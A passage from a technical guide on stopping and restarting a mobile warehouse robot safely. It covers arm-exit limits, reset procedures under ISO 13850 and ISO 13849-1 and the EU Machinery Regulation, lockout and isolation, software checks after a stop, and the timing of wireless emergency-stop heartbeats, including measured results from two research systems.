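| Withdraw the arm | Finish withdrawing, then park | 2 s | The arm would stick out into the aisle |

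The 35 cm limit comes from the crate's balance. An evenly loaded crate tips once more than half its length (30 cm) extends beyond the edge, and the other 5 cm allows for uneven contents. At 1.5 m/s the robot covers almost 30 m in 20 seconds, so the warehouse needs a parking bay within that distance along every route. Where an arm exit ends with "park", the 20-second driving limit starts once the arm is retracted.

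Suppose an order is cancelled when a robot has 20 cm of a crate on the shelf. The robot draws the crate back onto its base, which takes three seconds, and starts driving to a bay. If a picker steps in front of it, the scanner still triggers a protective stop. If the picker presses the emergency stop while the crate is still in the air, the arm stops and the gripper keeps holding the crate. The robot must not resume the movement by itself after the reset, because a person may have moved the crate or reached under the arm.

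If an exit overruns its limit, the robot makes a normal stop and alerts the supervisor. The designer should check that the gripper can hold the crate until someone arrives, including after a power failure. If the vacuum tank lasts five minutes and the nearest technician is ten minutes away, the robot needs a mechanical catch or a larger tank.

Using one stopping procedure for the whole task would be simpler but can be dangerous. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the humanoid always returned to the same standing posture when stopped. The monitor's risk estimate was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down an object, and in most of the unsafe stops, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. An arm inside a shelf has to come out the way it went in before it can move to any standard position.

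Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording who approved each exit, what authority the robot had throughout the action, and how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors. This last delay adds to the limits in the table. If a withdrawal takes two seconds to pass through the fleet computer, the robot could finish an entire arm movement before receiving it. Testing withdrawals at random moments can reveal phases missing from the table (see "Testing the stop, the reset and the command link").

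## Resetting and restarting after a stop

After the emergency stop, the example robot stands in the aisle with its brakes clamped and a carton jammed under its front edge. People come closer to it than during normal work. The technician kneels beside the wheels, a picker leans over to look, and the man at the bottom shelf may still be crouching in front. If the robot moved even a few centimetres, it could crush a hand, so recovery has to follow a fixed order.

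### The recovery sequence

| Step | Who does it | From where | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cause | Technician, with the person who pressed the button | At the robot | The same fault happens again, perhaps with someone closer |
| 2. Free anyone trapped | Whoever is nearest, using the manual brake release | At the robot | The robot restarts with someone under it |
| 3. Clear the area | Technician | Walking all the way round the robot | The robot drives at someone on its far side |
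| 4. Disengage the button | Technician | At the button that someone pressed | The stop stays active |
| 5. Reset | Technician | At a separate reset control on the robot | Twisting the button would be enough to free the robot, even with its far side out of sight |
| 6. Restart | Technician, or the supervisor with a view of the area | Out of the arm's reach | The robot would move off while the technician was still touching it |

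If someone is hurt, the first two steps are reversed, because a person with a leg trapped under the base must be freed before anyone investigates. Section 1.7.4.2 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the instructions to explain what to do after an accident, how to clear a blockage safely, and how to carry out the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". For the example robot, the instructions should show where the brake release is and warn against using it on a ramp unless someone is holding the robot. Otherwise the robot would roll, since gravity pulls it down a 5% slope with about 147 newtons, two and a half times its rolling resistance.

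Clause 4.1.4 of ISO 13850, quoted in IDEC's *Intended resetting*, requires the instructions to tell users to inspect the machinery for the reason for the stop before they disengage the device. However, the button can be released without an inspection. If the picker has gone back to work by the time the technician arrives, the technician may see nothing wrong and twist the button to release it. The site can reduce this risk by having whoever presses a button stay with the robot, and by having the safety controller record which button triggered the stop and what the robot was doing.

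ISO requires an intentional human action for the reset, but anyone can twist a button to release it. Clause 4.3.6 of ISO 13850 advises against using a button that only a key can release, because someone may leave the key in the button and the next person to hit it could injure their hand. A key switch or card reader on the separate reset control keeps untrained people from resetting the robot without this danger.

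If one person presses the emergency stop button on a robot and another presses the one at the end of the aisle, each button has to be disengaged at its own location. *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, from the safety-controls manufacturer Pilz, interprets ISO 13850 as allowing a reset only at the device that started the stop. It adds that the designer can provide further reset devices where the affected area is not fully visible from the button. This applies to the aisle button, because a technician standing beside it cannot see under every robot. One solution is to put a reset control at each end of the aisle and require the technician to press both within a minute, so that they have to walk through the aisle to reset the stop.

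### Why reset and restart are separate

Under section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, disengaging an emergency stop device must not restart the machine but "only permit restarting". ISO 13850 has the same rule. It protects a technician who has to stand within reach of the robot's arm to release a stop button by twisting it, and who needs time to step back before the robot moves again.

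A diagram in the first edition of ISO 13850, by ISO (1996), already places a reset between the emergency stop and the point at which the machinery can restart. The foreword to the 2006 edition lists two significant changes: the reset has to be manual, and emergency stop devices have to latch mechanically. ISO does not give a reason there, but without these changes a stop could end before anybody has looked under the robot, either because the button springs back when the picker lets go or because a program clears the stop after ten seconds.

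Section 1.2.3 of Annex III requires the deliberate use of a control to start a machine or to restart it after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". The control can be one other than the normal start button if using it creates no hazard. The exception for non-hazardous starts in automatic mode also applies to restarts.

After every emergency stop, the example robot should wait for a person's start command before it accepts jobs from the fleet computer. Otherwise, the fleet computer could start the robot one second after a technician resets it, while the technician is still standing beside it. This arguably complies with section 1.2.4.3, because the reset itself did not start the robot, and that section does not apply to the wheels anyway. But the start is hazardous, so the automatic-mode exception does not apply.

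### The manual reset function

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, has its own rules for a manual reset after a safeguard stops a machine. They are in clause 5.2.2.3 of the 2023 edition, according to IBF's comparison of editions. Older manuals cite clause 5.2.2 for the same subject.

DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), an information sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers, quotes the rules of the 2006 edition. The reset must:

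- use a separate, manually operated device
- work only if all safety functions and safeguards are operational
- not start any movement or create a hazard by itself
- be a deliberate action
- allow the control system to accept a separate start command
- take effect only when the person releases the control

Under the last rule, the controller accepts a reset only when the reset signal switches from on to off, so a jammed button cannot reset anything while it stays jammed. If the controller only checked whether the signal was on, a button jammed down would cancel every future stop as soon as it occurred.

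The DGUV sheet examines whether a controller could also react safely when the button is pressed, provided it detects the change in the signal. It assumes that a safety controller evaluates the signal and compares what happens when the wiring or the button fails.

| Fault | Reset when pressed | Reset when released |
|---|---|---|
| The button sticks down | One reset goes through; the controller can detect the fault at the next stop | No reset, unless the button later springs back |
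| A short circuit switches the signal on while the robot awaits a reset | Unwanted reset | No reset, unless the signal later drops |
| The wire is already broken | No reset | No reset |
| Interference causes a brief pulse | Possible unwanted reset | Possible unwanted reset |

Neither method detects every fault immediately. With a reset on pressing, the controller has to check at each new stop that the reset signal is off. Protected cabling can rule out the short circuit. Filtering deals with the interference, which the manufacturer can demonstrate by testing with stronger interference than usual. DGUV concludes that evaluating the signal correctly matters more than which change triggers the reset. It also describes a combination in which pressing resets the safeguard, and the controller uses the release to check for faults before it permits a start.

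According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the standard now requires a monitored signal change, which may be either the press or the release. Some product documentation still follows the older rule. For example, the help pages of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, still give reset on release as the standard's requirement. Resetting on release satisfies both editions and has no disadvantage for the example robot. An assessor working to the 2023 edition should not reject a reset on pressing if the controller monitors the signal properly.

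Under the older text, adding a manual reset must not reduce the safety of the function it belongs to. DGUV argues that the reset does not necessarily need its own performance level (PL) because it does not reduce risk on its own, and cites a recommendation endorsed by the European Commission. This is reasonable for the signal from the button, but the part of the safety controller that holds the stop until the reset arrives belongs to the stop function. If the stop function has to reach PL d, a memory fault that erases the stop counts as a dangerous failure of that function.

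The person at the reset control needs a good view of the danger zone, and the control normally has to be outside that zone. Otherwise a technician inside a fenced cell could reach through the fence, press reset and still be standing next to the robot. According to an interview in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, ISO 13855 used to require only that the reset device be out of reach from the danger zone. The 2024 edition treats the position in more detail. Its scope, as summarized by ISO, includes where safety-related manual controls are placed in relation to people inside the safeguarded space.

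These rules are hard to apply to a mobile robot because its danger zone moves with it. A reset control on its body is always inside the zone, and the robot often can't be seen from a control on a wall. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) acknowledges that its examples come mostly from stationary factory machines and that it did not consider whether mobile machinery has special requirements. The example robot's reset control is best placed on its body, so that the technician can look underneath. This is safe because the reset cannot cause movement. The control that starts the robot should be usable from outside the arm's reach.

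### Protective stops that end by themselves

If a robot brakes for passing pickers twenty times an hour and a technician takes 90 seconds to arrive each time, the robot spends half of every hour waiting. Some protective stops can therefore end automatically, which section 1.2.3 permits in automatic mode if it causes no hazard.

The need for a manual reset depends on whether a person can be in danger without the safeguard detecting them. DGUV explains that a manual reset is needed in practice where someone can step behind a light curtain or pressure mat, and for interlocked guards. It is not needed where the risk assessment shows that other measures, such as suitable detection of people, prevent an unexpected start. Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell needs a manual reset because a person who walks through its light curtain may end up inside the cell, where the beam no longer detects them.

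The example robot's scanner travels with it and keeps watching the space ahead during the stop. A picker who pauses in front of the robot stays in the scanner's field, so the robot stays still. It can resume when the picker leaves. The designer might divide the robot's protective stops like this:

| Cause of the stop | What ends it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the scanner field | The field stays clear for 2 seconds | The scanner can still see the person |
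| Pressure on the bumper | Manual reset at the robot | The robot may have hit someone who is now on the floor |
| An open gate to a fenced zone | A closed gate and a manual reset outside it | Someone may be inside |
| A fault in the scanner, brakes or drives | Repair and a manual reset | The next stop might fail |

The 2-second delay is an assumption for this robot. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, has a clause called "Avoidance of automatic restart" (4.1.14 in the contents list from ISO (2023)). The free preview gives only the clause's title, so the designer needs the paid text to find the permitted conditions and any minimum delay. The clauses on detecting people and on warnings are also relevant. TÜV Rheinland (2021) numbers them 4.8.2 and 6.2, but its white paper predates the 2023 edition, so an assessor should confirm the numbers.

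A delay before restarting prevents the robot from lurching forward whenever someone briefly steps out of the scanner's field, for instance to reach for a second carton. At twenty stops an hour, a two-second delay takes up 40 seconds, or about 1% of the robot's time. The delay doesn't solve the problem of blind spots. For example, a scanner that scans across the aisle 20 cm above the floor cannot detect a picker who has climbed onto the bottom shelf and is leaning out over the robot's path.

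A slow start gives such a person more time to react. At 0.3 m/s the robot stops in 0.3 seconds and 6 cm. A person walking towards it covers 48 cm in that time, so the scanner needs a clear distance of only 0.54 m plus allowances, compared with 2.66 m at top speed. The robot can drive slowly for the first metre, then speed up as the scanner confirms that the longer field is clear.

A warning tone also helps. Under section 3.3.1 of Annex III, the general duty to give a warning before starting applies to a mobile machine only when it is reversing. A forward start without a warning can therefore comply with that section, but the risk assessment or ISO 3691-4 may still call for a warning.

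DGUV's article on the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 lists restart conditions among the details the designer must specify for each safety function. The table above could form part of that specification. "Resumes when clear" would be too vague to test because it doesn't state which sensor must be clear or for how long.

### Whether a remote supervisor may reset

After someone presses the robot's own emergency stop button, a remote supervisor cannot complete the reset, because someone has to release the latched button by hand. The manufacturer should not add a motor that releases the button or a software command that bypasses it. ISO 13850 requires a person to reset the stop intentionally by disengaging the device, and Pilz specifically rejects a reset from a control centre.

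EU law is less direct. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III says that the supervisory function may "only" allow a supervisor to take the listed actions, and a reset is not among them. The same Regulation treats disengaging an emergency stop and restarting as different acts, so a manufacturer would have a weak argument that permission to start the robot includes whatever has to happen first. A supervisor may therefore give the start command after a technician has reset the robot on site, under the same conditions as any other remote start.

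It is less certain whether operators may remotely reset a protective stop that requires a manual reset, such as one triggered by a pressed bumper. There is no latched button to release by hand, and a warehouse with two technicians on the night shift has good reason to want remote resets. A camera above the aisle may show more than a technician can see from one side of the robot, but it will not show a hand under the base. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1:2023 newly requires remote access to be limited by default so that unnoticed people in the hazard zone are not harmed.

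Remote reset also has limited use. If the robot's sensors can establish that the area is empty, the robot can resume without a reset, and if they can't, the remote supervisor usually has no better evidence. The example robot should require an on-site reset for all latched stops. Anyone who wants an exception should have to show which view or sensor makes the remote check at least as good as walking around the robot.

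If the supervisor has a physical emergency stop button on their desk, the rule that the reset happens at the device means they would disengage it there, possibly two hundred kilometres from the robot. Disengaging the button should only withdraw the supervisor's own stop request, leaving the robot stopped until someone on site uses its reset control.

### Releasing a wireless stop

The shift leader's hand-held stop has the same problem on a smaller scale. The shift leader can press it beside the robot, walk to the canteen and disengage it there. ISO 13850 covers resetting emergency stops from cableless control stations in a separate clause, 4.6.2, but ISO's free preview shows only the clause's title. The contents list of IEC 62745, the standard for cableless control of machinery, also includes a clause on reset, 4.8 (IEC, 2017). A designer needs the full text of both standards before deciding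 on the reset procedure. A draft revision of IEC 62745 adds cybersecurity provisions (IEC, 2025), so the designer also needs to know which edition applies.

In a cautious design for the example robot, the hand-held unit can start a stop but cannot complete the reset. When the shift leader presses the unit's button, the robot's safety controller stores the stop. Disengaging the button removes the request, but the stored stop remains until a technician inspects the robot and resets it with the control on its body. The same procedure works if the unit's battery fails during an emergency, but there may be no signal that the button has been disengaged, so the technician should have to register a replacement unit before the reset.

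The shift leader also needs to know whether the hand-held unit works. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 warned against confusing active and inactive control devices where people can disconnect an emergency stop device. A unit with a flat battery has the same red button as a working one. Keeping dead units out of reach in a charging cupboard and fitting a light that shows a live connection would both reduce the risk of someone picking up a unit that doesn't work.

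### Why a stop is not isolation

A technician who pulls a carton from under a robot's base has their hands beside the wheels. The emergency stop keeps the motors off only while its circuits work and nobody resets it. Maintenance therefore requires isolation, which means physically disconnecting the robot's energy sources and making sure nobody can reconnect them.

The US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies to servicing and maintenance where an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could injure a worker. It requires an energy-isolating device, such as a disconnect switch, that physically prevents energy from reaching the machine. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices are expressly excluded from the definition of such a device, so an emergency stop button does not qualify. The worker shuts the machine down, isolates it, attaches a lock, makes any stored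 energy safe and verifies the isolation before starting work. Normally only the person who attached a lock may remove it.

IDEC recommends emergency stop switches that several workers can padlock in the pressed position, each with their own lock. IDEC notes that ISO 13850 does not require machines to prevent an unintended reset, so these switches are useful during set-up. However, if a fault in the safety controller bypasses the button, the motors can start while it is still locked. A US employer cannot use a locked push button in place of a locked disconnect switch.

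The rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Removing an empty tray from the gripper fifty times a shift might qualify, but pulling a crushed carton from under a 300 kg robot after an emergency stop is much less likely to.

The US rule applies to employers, while section 1.6.3 of the EU's Annex III requires manufacturers to give machines clearly identified means of isolation from all their energy sources. The isolators must be lockable if reconnecting the energy could endanger people, or if the operator cannot check from every accessible point that the energy is still cut off. Unplugging the charger is not enough to isolate a battery-powered robot, and section 3.5.1 separately requires an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery.

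Some energy remains after that, so the vacuum tank may still hold a crate, and a raised arm can fall if its brake fails. The technician should lower or support the arm and release the vacuum before reaching underneath. Section 1.6.3 allows certain circuits to stay connected, for instance to hold parts or protect information, if special steps keep the operator safe. On the example robot, the planning computer can stay on while the isolator cuts the supply to the motors, brakes and arm. This avoids a reboot and preserves the record of what happened.

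Technicians usually check that a robot is isolated from its power supply by pressing start and seeing that nothing moves. This test does not work while the emergency stop is engaged, because the robot would not start even with full power. The technician has to measure the voltage or read an indicator that shows directly whether the motor supply is live.

Under section 1.2.6, restoring the power must not make the machine start unexpectedly. The robot should therefore return to its previous stopped condition when the technician closes the isolator again. A safety controller that restarts with an empty memory would lose a latched bumper stop, and staff would soon learn to reset the robot by switching it off and on. The controller can avoid this by requiring a manual reset after every loss of power.

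### What the planning software must discard or check

The safety controller can confirm that the robot is allowed to move, but not that its planned movement still makes sense. During a stop of several minutes, someone may have pushed the robot, taken its crate or parked a trolley in its path. The planning software should therefore discard everything that depended on the situation before the stop and check the rest.

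If the supervisor presses start during the stop and the software stores the command, the robot could move as soon as the technician resets it. ISO 13850 prohibits a reset from causing movement. The simplest protection is to delete all waiting movement commands at the stop and again at the reset. The safety controller can also number the stops and reject any command that does not carry the latest number, so that a delayed message from before the stop has no effect when it arrives. An attacker could forge this number, a problem covered in "Building an authenticated command link".

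Learned models also need to be reset after a stop. Some produce a second or more of arm movement at a time, which the motors carry out step by step. If a stop interrupts the sequence, the remaining steps will be based on camera images that may be minutes old when the robot restarts. The software should delete those steps and run the model again on new images. It should also clear any memory the model carries from one moment to the next.

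The motor controllers can also make the robot jerk when power returns. Suppose the technician rolls the robot back 40 cm to free the carton, but the controller keeps its old target position. Once the power is back, the controller detects a 40 cm error and corrects it by driving the robot forward, toward the technician. Before the motors get power, the software has to set each target to the actual position and clear any correction that has built up.

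The robot must then work out where it is. If its wheel sensors were off, they may not have recorded the movement. If the technician turned the robot by 5 degrees and the software did not register the turn, the robot would be 87 cm off course after 10 m, enough to hit a rack. It should compare its scanner readings with the map and remain still if they do not match.

The load needs a separate check because a heavier load lengthens the stopping distance. A picker may also have removed the crate to make room, or put it back crooked. The arm can check the weight at low speed after the restart, but until it has, the safety controller should assume the heaviest permitted load. If the gripper detects a crate but the camera does not, the robot should wait for the technician.

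Finally, the software has to check the fleet computer to confirm that the job still exists, because another robot may have collected the order. The software should plan a new route from the robot's current position, using up-to-date information about blocked aisles, even if the result is the same as the old route.

If any of these checks fails, the robot stays stopped and displays the reason. These checks cannot replace a reset or a check by the safety controller, because the planning software may contain the fault that caused the emergency.

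### A timed recovery

Suppose the nearest technician is 150 m away when the picker hits the button. The stopping time below is based on the robot's braking, and the walking time on a speed of 1.6 m/s. The other times are assumptions.

| Time (min:s) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The picker presses the button |
| 0:01 | The robot is at rest with its brakes clamped |
| 0:10 | The man at the shelf is clear and unhurt; the alert reaches the technician |
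| 1:44 | The technician arrives and asks the picker what happened |
| 2:15 | Having found the carton, the technician opens and locks the isolator and checks that the motor supply is dead |
| 2:40 | The technician releases the brakes by hand, rolls the robot back 40 cm, pulls out the carton and lets the brakes clamp again |
| 3:40 | The technician removes the lock and closes the isolator; the robot stays stopped |
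| 4:00 | The technician walks round the robot and sends onlookers away |
| 4:30 | The technician twists the button to disengage it, then presses and releases the reset control |
| 4:35 | The planning software discards the old route and checks position and load while the technician steps back |
| 4:50 | The technician gives the start command from the pendant, and a warning tone sounds |
| 4:53 | The robot moves off at 0.3 m/s |

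The recovery takes 293 seconds, including 94 for the technician to walk to the robot. The walk round it, the reset, the software checks and the warning tone take 53 seconds, or 18% of the total. Training someone in each aisle would shorten the recovery more than cutting those checks would. A trained person 20 m away would arrive in about 13 seconds, reducing the recovery to roughly three and a half minutes. A remote reset would save almost no time in this case, because someone still has to come and pull out the carton.

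## Stopping a robot over a radio or network link

The shift leader's hand-held stop, the buttons at the aisle ends and the supervisor's screen all send commands to the example robot by radio or over a network. A cable from a button to the safety controller rarely fails, and the robot stops if it breaks. Radio links drop out many times a day, usually for a fraction of a second. The designer has to make the robot stop when a link is lost, but not so often that staff look for ways to bypass the stop function.

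### Why a stop message is not enough

If a hand-held unit transmits only when the shift leader presses its stop button, the robot will keep driving if the unit's battery is flat, the shift leader is out of range, or a steel rack blocks the signal. In each case the robot receives nothing, so it cannot distinguish a failed stop command from normal operation. If the robot acknowledged each command, the unit could warn the shift leader when no acknowledgement arrived, but this would not stop the robot.

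The solution is for the unit to send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The safety controller lets the robot move only while valid heartbeats keep arriving, and stops it if none arrives within a set time limit. A wired stop circuit works in the same way, stopping the robot when the current is interrupted.

Each heartbeat should include the state of the button. When the shift leader presses it, the unit sends the new state immediately and repeats it in every later heartbeat. If the first message gets lost, the next one delivers the stop a moment later, and if they all get lost, the time limit stops the robot.

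Because of the heartbeat, the robot also cannot run without the unit. If the shift leader carries the unit to a canteen beyond radio range, every robot assigned to it stops. The site therefore needs a way to sign a unit off, for example by placing it in a charging dock that removes it from the robots' lists. The button on a signed-off unit does nothing, which creates a different danger (see "A button that looks live").

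### What EU law requires

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that a failed or faulty connection in a wireless control "shall not lead to a hazardous situation". The old Directive more specifically required an automatic stop when a cableless control did not receive correct signals. The new wording accommodates machines that are unsafe to stop abruptly, but a manufacturer who chooses a different response must show that it is safe.

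Section 1.2.6 covers network connections of every kind, wired or wireless. Neither the interruption of a connection, nor its return, nor its fluctuation may create a hazard. For the example robot, this has several practical consequences:

- If heartbeats return while the robot is braking, it must finish the stop.
- When the connection comes back, the robot must not set off unexpectedly.
- If the link fails while the fleet computer is sending new settings, the robot must not run on a hazardous mixture of old and new ones.
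- The scanner must keep working without the network or else trigger a stop.

Only section 3.3.3 expressly requires something like a heartbeat. It says that a remotely driven machine must stop if it does not receive a validation signal. This requirement applies to the example robot only if the manufacturer offers remote driving. In autonomous mode, a heartbeat is the simplest way to meet the two general requirements. The Regulation does not specify the time limit, so the manufacturer has to calculate and justify one.

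### The standard for wireless controls

IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017) distinguishes between an emergency stop, a "general safe stop" and an automatic stop. Voting on a draft revision closed in February 2026, and the European listing gives June 2027 as the publication date. The draft is marked on its cover as not for reference use, so a technical file should cite the 2017 edition, but the draft is a good guide to the committee's thinking.

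The draft calls a stop "active" if the unit sends a stop signal, and "passive" if the receiver stops the machine because no valid signal arrives. Every safety-related wireless control must have an automatic stop and at least one safety stop that a person triggers with a control provided for that purpose. Each safety function must reach at least PL c with category 3, or SIL 1 with hardware that tolerates one fault. The example robot's emergency stop is designed for PL d, so its wireless part should meet that level too.

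Several of the draft's other rules deal with faults that a designer could easily overlook.

| Rule in the draft | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A valid signal must pass the error check and carry the receiver's address | Heartbeats from a neighbouring unit keep the robot running after its own unit has failed |
| After a reconnection, the receiver ignores hazardous commands until it gets a "neutral" message, which commands no hazardous movement | A wireless pendant with a jammed key moves the arm as soon as someone replaces its battery |
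| A person can readily end the transmission, for instance by removing the battery without a tool, and the machine then stops | The shift leader has no second way to stop the robot if the button jams |
| Collars are at least as high as the buttons they protect | A dropped unit lands on a button and sends a hazardous command |

The draft also requires a key, an access code or similar means to prevent unauthorised use. On a stop-only unit, the code should control who may sign the unit on or off. Requiring a code before each stop would violate the rule that a single human action is enough.

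According to a note in the draft, which cites IEC 60204-1, a wireless device cannot be a machine's only means of starting an emergency stop. However good its radio is, the example robot therefore still needs the buttons on its body.

The IEC standard excludes wireless communication between parts of machines that are not operator control stations. It clearly covers the hand-held unit, and also the supervisor's desk if the desk connects to the robot by radio. It appears to exclude the link to the fleet computer, which assigns jobs without an operator.

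### How safety protocols handle a bad network

Ordinary access points and switches can lose, delay or repeat messages, or deliver them to the wrong robot. Certifying every device on the network would be expensive, and the site would have to repeat the work after each upgrade. Engineers avoid this by designing safety protocols for a network that may accidentally do anything to a message. The safety controllers at the two ends add their own checks and stop the machine if a check fails. Established protocols that use this "black channel" approach include PROFIsafe, CIP Safety and FSoE (Fail Safe over EtherCAT).

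| Accidental error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A rack blocks the signal | Time limit |
| Delay | A busy access point holds messages back | Time limit with a sequence number or time stamp |
| Repetition or wrong order | A switch delivers an old "not pressed" after a new "pressed" | Sequence number |
| Wrong destination | Robot 14 receives a heartbeat meant for robot 41 | Address |
| Corruption | Interference changes "pressed" to "not pressed" | Checksum |

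Delay is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose a queue in the network grows until every heartbeat arrives two seconds late. The heartbeats still arrive ten times a second and in order, so a simple timer on the robot does not detect the delay. At top speed the robot would travel 3 m before it received a "pressed" message. To catch this, the robot can send a fresh number, which the unit returns with the button's state. The robot measures the round trip on its own clock and discards any reply that takes too long.

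A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. A few corrupted messages will pass by chance, and the draft of IEC 62745 gives two ways to limit how often that happens. One is to keep the probability of an undetected error below 10⁻⁸ per message when interference corrupts one bit in a thousand. The other is to ensure that any two messages of the same length differ in a minimum number of bit positions, called the Hamming distance. This minimum is 4 or one-twentieth of the message's length in bits, whichever is greater.

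Safety functions also have to meet an hourly limit:

Λ = R × ν × b

Here R is the probability of an undetected error per message, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. The result, Λ, must be less than 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function.

Suppose the maker of the hand-held unit specifies 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and ten robots each receive ten heartbeats a second. Then ν is 36,000 and b is 10. A checksum that just met the limit of 10⁻⁸ per message would let through 0.0036 errors per hour, or about one every twelve days. The hourly limit is 10⁻⁹, so R must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

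A good 32-bit checksum can achieve this on a short message. For example, a checksum with a Hamming distance of 6 on a 120-bit message detects any combination of up to five wrong bits. At one error per thousand bits, the probability of exactly six wrong bits is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If roughly one in 2³² of the messages with six wrong bits passes the check, R is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹, and larger numbers of errors add little. These calculations apply only to accidental errors, because anyone who knows the formula can compute a correct checksum for a forged message ("Which commands must be authenticated").

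### How far the robot travels

Suppose the unit sends a heartbeat every 100 ms and the safety controller allows 300 ms without a valid one. In the worst case, the link fails immediately after a heartbeat and the shift leader presses the button at that moment. The robot drives on at 1.5 m/s for 300 ms, which adds 0.45 m to its local stopping distance of 0.90 m, for a total of 1.35 m.

A shorter limit reduces the distance but makes false stops more likely. If each heartbeat independently has a 1% chance of getting lost, the probability of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The unit sends 864,000 heartbeats a day, so a robot that runs round the clock would make about 0.86 false stops a day, and forty such robots would make about 35.

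Allowing a fourth miss raises the limit to 400 ms and adds another 0.15 m, for a total of 1.50 m. It reduces false stops to one every 116 days or so per robot, or one every three days for the fleet of forty.

| Heartbeat interval | Misses that stop the robot | Total stopping distance | False stops per robot, with 1% independent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 3 | 1.35 m | 0.86 a day |
| 100 ms | 4 | 1.50 m | One in 116 days |
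| 50 ms | 6 | 1.35 m | One in about 1,600 years |

Sending heartbeats twice as often appears to be the better choice because it does not increase the distance the robot travels before stopping. However, it uses more battery and radio time, and with many robots the extra traffic can cause packet loss.

The timer also needs a small margin. If it expires at exactly 300 ms and the third heartbeat is 5 ms late, losing two messages in a row is enough to stop the robot. With 1% loss, this would happen up to 86 times a day. Setting the timer to 320 ms allows for such delays and adds only 3 cm to the stopping distance.

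### Why bursts of loss spoil the estimate

The calculation assumes that losing one heartbeat does not make losing the next more likely, which is rarely true of radio links. When the robot drives behind a rack of metal parts, the signal may disappear for half a second, and every heartbeat sent in that time is lost.

Suppose the average loss is still 1%, but all of it comes in half-second bursts. One per cent of a day is 864 seconds, or 1,728 bursts. Each lasts longer than 300 ms, so each can stop the robot. The estimate rises from 0.86 false stops a day to 1,728. Allowing a fourth miss or sending heartbeats every 50 ms would make no difference.

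A supplier's figure for average packet loss is almost useless for choosing the time limit, because the designer needs to know how long the gaps last and where they occur when the racks are full and the other robots are running. If a few places cause most of the long gaps, adding an antenna there will help more than setting a longer limit everywhere.

The limit can also be longer if the robot moves more slowly. At 0.5 m/s its local stopping distance is 0.13 m, so with a one-second limit it would stop within 0.63 m, less than half the distance at full speed with the 300 ms limit. The safety controller can allow the longer limit where reception is poor, as long as it also enforces the lower speed there.

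### A wireless emergency stop that changes cells

A large warehouse needs several radio cells, and a device that moves between them has to disconnect from one and connect to the next. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues measured how long this switch takes in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024). They built their emergency stop on IO-Link Wireless, an industrial radio system for sensors and motors, and added a safety layer with a counter, an address, a checksum and cryptographic protection ("Building an authenticated command link").

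The team connected two base stations to a stationary device through shielded cables and used an adjustable attenuator to weaken the signal, as if the device were moving away. They cut the signal from one base station for two seconds, restored it and timed how long the device took to reconnect. They recorded 300 reconnections at each signal strength. Signal strength is in dBm, where a more negative number means a weaker signal.

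| Signal at the base station | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −37 dBm (strong) | 0.454 s | 0.475 s | 0.512 s |
| −67 dBm (moderate) | 0.454 s | 0.480 s | 0.512 s |
| −83 dBm (weak) | 0.454 s | 0.504 s | 1.157 s |
| −87 dBm (weak) | 0.482 s | 0.837 s | 2.105 s |
| −89 dBm (barely usable) | 0.463 s | 2.935 s | 5.938 s |

The safety layer accounts for only about 25 ms of these times. Moving from one base station to the other took about 0.1 seconds longer on average than reconnecting to the same one, with occasional delays of up to about 2.6 seconds at moderate signal strength. At −80 dBm, 99% of the handovers took less than 0.95 seconds.

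Even the fastest reconnection took longer than the example robot's 300 ms limit, so a robot using this system would stop every time it changed cells. A limit of 0.95 seconds would avoid most of those stops, but the robot could then travel 2.33 m after someone pressed the button. Even with that limit, a robot that changed cells a hundred times a day at −80 dBm would make about one false stop a day. These stops matter in practice because the system's rated range is only 10 m in industrial surroundings with several base stations active, according to Beuster and colleagues.

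The team considers the design suitable for modular production cells, where a short safety check after each change is acceptable. For faster uses, it suggests triggering the handover at a safe moment or place, or fitting the device with two radios so that one connects before the other disconnects. The second radio suits a warehouse robot better because it removes the gap in the connection.

### The Athena rescue robot

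Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025, *Athena*) used several radios. Athena is a 50 kg tracked rescue robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt with the same top speed as the example robot. Its remote stop is a hand-held unit with a twist-to-release button, and the parts for the sender and receiver cost less than €90.

The unit sends the button's state over three links at once. Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, a simple protocol for small wireless devices, each carry it 20 times a second, and LoRa, a slower long-range radio, carries it about nine times a second. The unit also sends any change of state immediately. If nothing arrives on any link for 300 ms, the receiver activates the emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors.

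The researchers switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings and measured the delay.

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| LoRa only, clear line of sight, 12 m | 249 ms | 268 ms |

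These figures show how long the power took to return after the unit released the stop. The team did not time the removal of power, because the voltage drains slowly from the measuring circuit and because the 300 ms limit could have cut the power first. Fabian and colleagues argue that a message's content has no significant effect on how long it takes to arrive. That is reasonable for the radio link, but it does not show how quickly the motors lose power or how far the robot then rolls. An assessor needs those measurements for an emergency stop.

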